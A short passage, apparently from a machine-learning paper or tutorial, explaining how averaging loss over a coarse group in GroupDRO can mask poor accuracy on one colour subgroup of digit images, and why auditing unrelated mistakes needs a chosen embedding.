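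This can hide a failure during both training and model selection. Suppose a network is 90% accurate on three of the unusual colours and 30% accurate on the fourth, with equal numbers of examples of each. Its accuracy on the hard branch is 75%, and GroupDRO uses only the average loss over the four colours. Splitting the branch again by correctness might isolate some of the fourth colour, but the new group would also include mistakes from the other three.

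An auditor also has to separate mistakes that have no common theme, such as green 3s, badly written 3s and mislabelled 8s. This requires a measure of which images resemble each other, so the auditor must still choose an embedding.
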